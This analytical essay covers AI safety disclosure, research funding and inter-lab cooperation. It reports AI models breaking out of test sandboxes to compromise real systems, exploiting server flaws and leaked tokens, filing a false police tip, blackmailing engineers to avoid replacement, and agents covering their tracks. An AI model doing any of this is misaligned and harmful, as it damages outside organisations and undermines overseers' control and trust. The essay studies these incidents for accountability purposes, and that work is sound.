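On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

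Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, had left it connected. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* notes that Irregular had built the tests in all four cases. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards.

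OpenAI therefore received the bad publicity for its failure, and Anthropic learned where to look for the same problem. Other labs could learn from both, and Anthropic urged them to run similar searches. Some had reason to, since The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test.

The first company to disclose can face legal action as well as bad publicity. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if the victim of such an attack filed a criminal complaint. Prosecutors could find a company's own report useful as evidence.

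### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a longer list of things Claude had done on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. When a university's public analysis tool gave Claude Mythos Preview an error, the model found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after a practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to get data directly from the server.

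A less sophisticated incident made the headlines. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it had seen somebody nearby who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators.

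Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police made the tip public before Anthropic's report came out. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and only nine more to tell the police, so better monitoring would have shortened the delay far more than a greater willingness to admit mistakes.

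The police had not known about the tip, so Anthropic could probably have kept it secret. Although the incident had almost no practical effect, disclosing it brought the company a public rebuke and news coverage around the world. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders but makes some tests less realistic.

On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, officials in the Trump administration said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

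### Why the company that looks gets the headline

A company that tests its models for a fault can look worse than competitors whose models have the same fault. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which a newer model was about to replace it. The model threatened to reveal an engineer's private information in 84% of runs. The resulting headlines, such as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, were only about Claude.

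Anthropic then ran a similar test on 16 models from several companies. The Decoder's *Blackmail becomes go-to strategy for AI models facing shutdown* gives some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Claude did worst, but Anthropic had tailored the scenario to its own models, and the others did nearly as badly. Anyone who read only the first story would have thought Claude had an unusual defect. When a company tests competitors' models alongside its own, readers get a fairer picture, and publishing a fault in its own model does the company less harm.

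Even a careful report can produce an alarming headline. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying that two models had supported such weapons work "in small ways" during tests, but the headline omits that qualification. By contrast, O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* strongly commends the company for publishing its blackmail results and says most other developers would probably have preferred to stay silent.

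The same article gives an example of how regulation can encourage silence. In 1977 its author was an intern at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory. A colleague worked out how to count the money callers had put into pay phones for calls that did not go through. The company owed them this money, and in most states unclaimed debts went to the state. The manager told everyone never to mention the discovery, because regulators might make the company pay if they learned it could calculate the debt.

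### What disclosure laws can change

Suppose admitting an incident costs a company 1 unit in lost sales, legal bills and damage to its reputation, and being caught hiding it costs 5. If the incident has a 5% chance of coming out anyway, hiding it costs only 0.25 on average. A company that cared only about money would stay silent unless the chance was above 20%.

A law can raise the penalty for concealment, but at a 5% chance of discovery, the fine would have to be more than 15 units for a company to do better by being honest. It may be easier to raise the chance of discovery. If outside evaluators with access to the company's records would find half of all hidden incidents, the company would lose 2.5 units on average by concealing one, so it would report incidents even without a fine. This supports Amodei's proposal that embedded evaluators should report incidents and that governments should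 require every frontier company to admit the evaluators. Applying the rule to every company also prevents a secretive company from looking safer than an honest one.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The testing requirement matters because a company that never looks for failures has nothing to report. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only after searching thousands of old records. A law that punished companies for the incidents they knew about would discourage such searches.

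Legal deadlines seem to make companies publish more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and xAI released fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The companies did not always commit themselves to more, however, and some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

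### What openness has cost so far

The most open companies have not obviously suffered for it. The institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and DeepMind a B−, and the other six companies a D+ or lower. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI, according to Nolan. Openness is therefore unlikely to drive many staff away. It could still have lost Anthropic some staff or customers, with the company's products and rapid growth outweighing the loss. A company that is doing well can also withstand bad publicity more easily.

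A fairer test would compare a company's sales just before and after it disclosed a failure with those of a similar company that had disclosed nothing. Companies have daily sales figures but do not publish them. Olson's column in Mint cites a Stanford University study from late 2025 suggesting that AI companies have become more secretive in general.

Comparing the companies' safety records is even harder. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading developers have had other incidents that they missed or didn't disclose. If so, the companies that report the most failures may be the ones that search most thoroughly. Outside evaluators could check this by searching the same number of test records at each company with the same method. Companies could also state how many safety papers their reviewers delayed or rejected each year without revealing the papers'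 contents.

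## Universities, nonprofits and labs without products

When a company publishes a safety method, its competitors can use it to win customers. A university has no AI model to sell and no customers to lose, but it competes with other universities for grants, students, staff and citations. A professor who takes up safety research in place of another subject falls behind colleagues elsewhere if that subject would have brought in more of these.

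### Why universities publish

Academics earn their reputations by publishing. Universities hire and promote people partly on where they have published and how often others cite them, and funders consider the same record when they award grants. A well-known group also attracts better doctoral students, who do much of its research.

In the earlier example of two firms, a firm had reason to publish only if it gained more from publishing than the 3 it lost for each unit its rival gained. A university has no sales to lose, so its loss is 0, and even a little credit is reason enough to publish.

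Academics keep results to themselves for a while because the credit goes to whoever publishes first. A group that spends three extra months checking its work may lose that credit to a less careful one. This race is milder than the one between companies, since the losers can still read and use the winner's result.

### Safety's share of AI papers

If safety research hurt academic careers, few people would choose it without special funding. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from its title and abstract.

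| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside the specialist safety community, who presumably thought the subject would not harm their careers. Some of them may just have relabelled their existing work as safety research, which would be hard to detect with a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts.

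*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar rise at ten conferences, from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Safety overtook AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Silva objects that safety has drawn political attention away from people AI already harms. Academics who study racial discrimination may be losing money or jobs to safety research as a result, but these counts don't show whether they are.

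Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 12% of generative AI papers from six American universities and 16% of those from five companies. Universities might be expected to have the higher share, since they lose fewer sales by doing safety research. The companies' share is probably inflated, though, because they keep much of their capability research secret.

### Whether safety papers earn more citations

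*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a project that tracks scientific research, counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety, broadly defined, from 2018 to 2023. They averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for all AI articles. A year earlier, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported averages of 33 and 16.

These averages don't show that a given researcher would gain citations by switching to safety, because a field's fast growth alone can raise its average. Suppose every paper cites ten papers from the previous year in its own field. If the field doubles in size, each older paper receives 20 citations, but if it grows by 38%, each receives about 14. Between 2024 and 2025, safety papers at the three conferences roughly doubled, while all papers grew by roughly 38%, so in this example safety papers would have received about 45% more citations without being any better.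 Fast growth also pulls the average down, because more of the field's papers are new and have had little time to collect citations.

A fairer test would pair each safety paper with a non-safety paper from the same conference, year and university, and compare their citations after three years. The conference data are public, so this would take few resources. Until then, the averages make it unlikely that a focus on safety greatly reduces a paper's citations, but they are weak evidence that it increases them.

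Academics have trouble competing with the companies for attention. In Strauss and colleagues' data, generative AI papers from the universities averaged 22 citations, while those from the companies averaged 78. OpenAI's papers averaged 278. But company papers are not always cited more. In ETO's *AI safety*, articles from Carnegie Mellon University averaged 90 citations, ahead of Meta's 71 and Amazon's 59.

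### Money for outside research

Grants for safety research have grown even faster than the number of papers. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that also makes grants, estimates how much the main funders give. Its figures include funding for policy and training as well as research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
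| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Including the six other funders that Manifund lists, the total is about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets.

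Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, raised more than $30 million from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

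Universities get more of their money from programmes such as the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute set up in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round had £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000. More than 800 people from 466 institutions applied, and about one in 13 succeeded. The institute asked only the 101 best applicants for full proposals, which saved most of the others weeks of wasted work.

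UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million and also offers researchers cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". The institute had promised another round in summer 2026 but now says a similar programme that year is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty is a serious problem for universities, because doctoral students need support for several years.

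American universities can apply to AI Forge, a government programme that pays about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

### Too little computing power, and access on the developer's terms

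The evidence that academics lack computing power comes mostly from what funders offer. For example, Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, which suggests that earlier budgets limited their work. But a lot of safety research needs little computing power. The safety training in Huang and colleagues' experiments took only minutes. The shortage matters more for work that requires training a large model or running many long tests of AI agents.

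Extra computing power doesn't help a researcher who can't get access to the model. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with developers usually limit access tightly, and that the company often has to approve publication. This removes much of the benefit for a university, since the company can block the publications that earn academics credit.

Open-weight models are a good substitute for closed models for many purposes. Mozilla estimated that they are about four months behind the best closed models. If that is right, academics can study most kinds of misbehaviour on them with only a short wait. They are less useful for checking a developer's claims about its own model, or for studying behaviour that only the most capable models show.

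### People who leave and results that age

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 25% of AI researchers at five top institutions move to industry. The figure covers all of AI, so the rate for safety researchers could be higher or lower. Strauss and colleagues point out that some researchers also return from industry.

When a safety researcher leaves for a frontier developer, the university loses a teacher and a source of grants, but the researcher may do the same work with more computing power and better access. The departure is therefore worse for the university than for safety research as a whole. The public also loses someone who could criticise the company freely. But universities benefit from this job market too, because students are more likely to choose a subject that leads to a well-paid job.

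Nonprofits can compete on pay more easily than universities with fixed salary scales. Coefficient Giving will fund "higher salaries to compete for top talent", and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Some of any extra funding may therefore raise pay instead of producing more research, at least until universities train more people.

Slow funding and peer review also put academics at a disadvantage. The Alignment Project accepted applications from July 30 to September 10, 2025, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced the first grants on February 19. By then, even those who applied on the last day had waited more than five months, longer than open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones. A private funder can be much quicker. Coefficient Giving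 approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation.

By the time grant-funded research has passed peer review, developers may have replaced the model it describes. Strauss and colleagues warn that tests built from the known failures of older models reveal little about new ones. Methods last longer than test results, and learning from human preferences, which a 2017 paper proposed for training AI on complex tasks, was still useful five years later.

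Researchers can avoid the wait by posting their work online before review. Nonprofits often do this, and they don't need a conference's approval to impress their funders. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count are about AI control, which suggests that much of this work appears elsewhere. An academic who publishes outside conferences may influence developers sooner but earn less credit from a promotion committee.

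### Dependence on the developers

Critics worry that outside researchers will be less critical of companies that fund them. OpenAI provided £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also back it. The project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a joint industry fund of just over $10 million that also gives grants to universities.

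Researchers have good reason to accept industry funding. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may be picking the best groups to support, but an ambitious academic would still want to be in a group they pick. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to big technology companies. They fear that commercial interests influence which questions researchers ask, which would be harder to notice than a false result.

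But most of the new money comes from elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for about a seventh of the 2026 total. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default gives its shares to a malaria charity so that it doesn't profit from policies it supports. Independent money can also pay for criticism. Redwood's largest new grant comes from Coefficient Giving, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

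This reply works for money but not for access. A group that turns down OpenAI's grant can apply to another funder, but only OpenAI can let it examine the company's unreleased models. Independent funding also creates dependence, because Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the expected total. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its two main donors, also pays for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. A nonprofit that disagrees with one group of grantmakers may therefore have few other funders to apply to.

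### A lab with $8 billion and no product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. He also wanted to escape commercial pressure, in his case by selling nothing until the company had built AI far more capable than people. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) puts its total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. That is more than four times what Manifund expects all the outside funders to give in 2026.

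In Gan's model, serving customers takes up 45% of each lab's computing power. If a lab had no customers but could still afford the same processors, it could raise safety's share from 5% to 50% without slowing down.

But labs that sell products can use revenue from customers to pay for processors. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion, more than twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year, but investors will have to keep paying for it.

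Those investors will eventually want a return. The company was worth $32 billion in 2025, so if they expect 20% a year, it will have to be worth about $80 billion by 2030. Each year without a product makes that valuation harder to justify. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cited an investment manager as saying that the company planned to release its first model that month. Singh's October profile mentioned no release.

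If Safe Superintelligence releases a model before reaching superintelligence, it will have given up its original plan. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* describes the promise to wait as what set the company apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. A release might have a harmless explanation, such as wanting outsiders to test the model. So far the evidence of commercial pressure comes from press reports and investors' remarks, but it fits the company's incentives well.

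Safe Superintelligence would still be in the race even with patient investors, because it is pursuing superintelligence, the prize that leads labs to cut corners in models of an AI race. The company intends to keep safety ahead of capability, but it published no research in its first two years, so outsiders can't judge whether it does. Unlike a university, it has also given other developers no safety methods to use, because it keeps its work secret.

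### Who gains and who loses

Nonprofits that specialise in safety gain the most from safety research. Funders support them because they do this research, so it doesn't take resources from another business, and a good result makes the next grant easier to get. Their main risks are losing staff to developers and losing the support of a dominant funder.

Most universities probably gain a little from safety research. Conferences accept the work, grants are growing and students want to learn the subject. The gains are largest for groups that can do useful research on open models or in mathematics, where they depend least on a developer's permission. A group that needs a closed model may spend years on work it can't publish, and a group that doesn't win a grant may fall behind colleagues who chose a subject with steadier funding.

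Having no product gives a lab like Safe Superintelligence more time, but only for as long as investors fund it. If its rivals build superintelligence first, it will have no customers to fall back on, so it still has a strong reason to hurry.

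## What can be done alone and what needs an agreement

Safe Superintelligence, like every other developer, can decide how much safety research it does but not how fast its rivals move. A developer can take some safety measures alone, but others work only if its rivals take them too. The table starts with the measures that need the least cooperation.

| Action | Who must agree | What each participant gives up | Whether others can see cheating |
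|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research | Nobody | Staff, money and computing power | There is no promise to break |
| Publishing it | Nobody | Any lead the findings gave | They see what a firm publishes but not what it withholds |
| Testing each other's models | Two firms, or each firm and an outside tester | Staff time, some secrets and some good publicity | Partly, since a firm can hold back its newest model |
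| Paying into a shared fund | The contributors | Money | Yes, because the fund knows who has paid |
| Keeping to a minimum level of safety spending | All close rivals | The freedom to move resources into capability research | Hardly, because a firm can relabel other work as safety |
| Pacing | All frontier developers, and in the end their governments | Time, and the sales that go with it | Only with access to unreleased work |

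An agreement can help even near the top of the table. Two firms that would each keep their findings secret may both be better off if they agree to publish. The hardest cases are at the bottom, where a firm that keeps its word falls furthest behind one that cheats, and is least likely to notice the cheating.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September 2026 plan for pacing follows a similar order. In the first step, each frontier company lets outside evaluators work among its staff. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to be legally difficult without government support. In the third, democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

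Amodei puts evaluators first because they make it possible to verify the later promises. Customers see only the models a company releases, so a company could announce a slower schedule and keep training a stronger model in private. Evaluators who can watch its training runs would have a good chance of noticing. His precedent is the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

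Letting evaluators in is also the only part of the plan that a company can start by itself. Evaluators at Anthropic make it more accountable to the public from the first day, but they can't tell anybody whether xAI is keeping a promise. They can support an agreement only once Anthropic's rivals have let evaluators in as well.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and OpenAI published its results that August. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at obeying the right instruction when two conflicted, but easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Claude often declined to answer when it might have been wrong, while the OpenAI models answered more questions and made up more of the answers. Anthropic found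 that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. The two companies still published their results, so rivals can evidently cooperate on a narrow task while in dispute over something else. It helped that neither had to reveal much. Both tested only models already on the market, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so some of the warnings arrived late. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

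Companies will show a neutral tester things they would not show a rival. In May 2026, METR published a report on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. Each company needed an agreement only with METR. This is more useful than mutual testing because it covers unreleased models and lets outsiders compare several companies at once.

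### Pooled money

The main joint body in the industry is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members have an agreement to share safety information, and its AI Safety Fund pays for independent research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of the agreement are public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members share their most useful findings or only the harmless ones.

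At just over $10 million, the fund could pay for about 17 grants of the average size awarded by the UK's Alignment Project. Anthropic alone took in that much revenue about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The grants may well have paid for good work at universities, but the fund is too small to have changed how much safety research gets done, and contributing to it has not put any member behind its competitors.

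A larger fund would run into the free-rider problem, but companies could solve it. Suppose that each dollar of pooled research is worth 30 cents to each of the Forum's six members. No member would pay a dollar on its own to get 30 cents back. But if all six paid a dollar, each would get $1.80 back, a gain of 80 cents. The members could put their money into an account that releases it only when everyone has paid, so they wouldn't have to trust each other to pay. A developer outside the Forum, such as xAI, would gain $1.80 without paying, but the six would still be better off than if none of them had paid.

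Pooled money suits only some kinds of research. An outside group can use a grant to study open models or work on theory, but the grant does not give it access to a company's latest training run. Research that needs such access depends on how much each company does itself.

### A floor on safety spending

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If every close rival did so, none would fall behind the others. That would be a big change. In Gan's model, each lab gives 5% of its computing power to safety research and 50% to capability research, so safety gets one eleventh of the research total. To raise that to a third without doing more research overall, a lab would have to move about 13% of its total computing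 power from capability to safety.

A company could also reach a third by relabeling research it already does as safety work. Suppose two firms each spend 100 units on research, with 10 going to work that only prevents harm, 60 to work that only improves capability, and 30 to work that does some of both, such as training with human feedback or making agents more reliable. They agree to spend at least a third on safety, and one of them cheats by counting mixed work as safety work.

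| | Only prevents harm | Mixed | Only improves capability | Share reported as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms before the agreement | 10 | 30 | 60 | 10% |
| Firm that moves resources | 34 | 30 | 36 | 34% |
| Firm that relabels | 10 | 30, of which it counts 24 as safety | 60 | 34% |

The honest firm has cut its pure capability research by 40%, and the other has changed nothing, yet both firms' figures would pass an audit. The second firm can call its work on human feedback safety research without lying, because the technique came out of alignment research and makes models safer in some ways. Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff ranged from about 16 people to about 200, depending on the date and the definition, which suggests how much room firms have in deciding what counts as safety work.

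OpenAI's own pledge shows how this can happen. In July 2023 the company promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the amount was fixed while the company grew. Spread evenly, it came to 5% of the 2023 total each year. If OpenAI's computing power had then tripled annually, the team's share would have fallen to a little over half a percent of the total by the third year. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

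In August 2024, after the team's leaders had left, Altman reaffirmed a commitment to spend at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. But as TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* points out, the original promise was to that particular team. The same 20% now covers a much broader range of work, so a company can meet the commitment with chatbot filters, tests before release and monitoring, all of which it would need anyway.

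A narrower promise is easier to check. Companies could agree on a list of projects that count as safety research and let outside reviewers inspect a random sample of what each company charges to safety. Reviewers would still argue about mixed projects, and a fixed list would discourage new ideas. Companies could also promise money to independent researchers, which would leave a clear record but would not support safety work inside the companies. Promising a dollar amount also leaves open what counts as safety spending. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, $1 billion would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

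A spending floor is therefore a poor basis for an agreement between rivals, at least until someone can inspect the work itself. Evaluators inside the companies would be best placed to do that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic went first in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15, 2026 that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

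OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for METR and three other research groups: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. The terms are much tighter than Anthropic's, as these details from CNA, thezvi and other reports show:

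| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo and Transluce may talk to |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; for Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
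| Publication | No veto, but limited redactions | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Apollo also is not allowed to publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

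These are reasonable pilot projects, but they don't do the job that led Amodei to put evaluators first. METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run, Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against the company, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand their models. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI promised its rivals that it would slow down, these assessors couldn't confirm that it had.

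Giving evaluators full access puts a developer's confidential information at risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, considers the need to protect intellectual property the main obstacle at both companies, since it applies even to a developer with no misconduct to hide.

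An earlier METR project shows that readers can check less when a company protects its secrets. On November 5, after 11 weeks with internal data, METR reported on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

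That is a fair argument, since the same leak could have made every company's models more dangerous. But the access was still useful. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and Anthropic did not stop it from saying so. Such an arrangement may be enough for an agreement between rivals, because an evaluator they all trust can tell them whether a company has kept its promise without showing them the evidence.

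Much then depends on whether they trust the evaluator. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

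Evaluators also need enough time and people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. A company could hide something from such a small team without much difficulty.

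### Promises without penalties

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and six executives signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a one-page voluntary commitment. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

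Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

- controls on its models during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

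The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an arrangement that is, for now, purely voluntary. The accord sets no minimum for safety research and no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could both comply while one did far more than the other.

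The chemical industry tried something similar. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that required members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. The association relied on members to report their own progress and did not punish those that made little.

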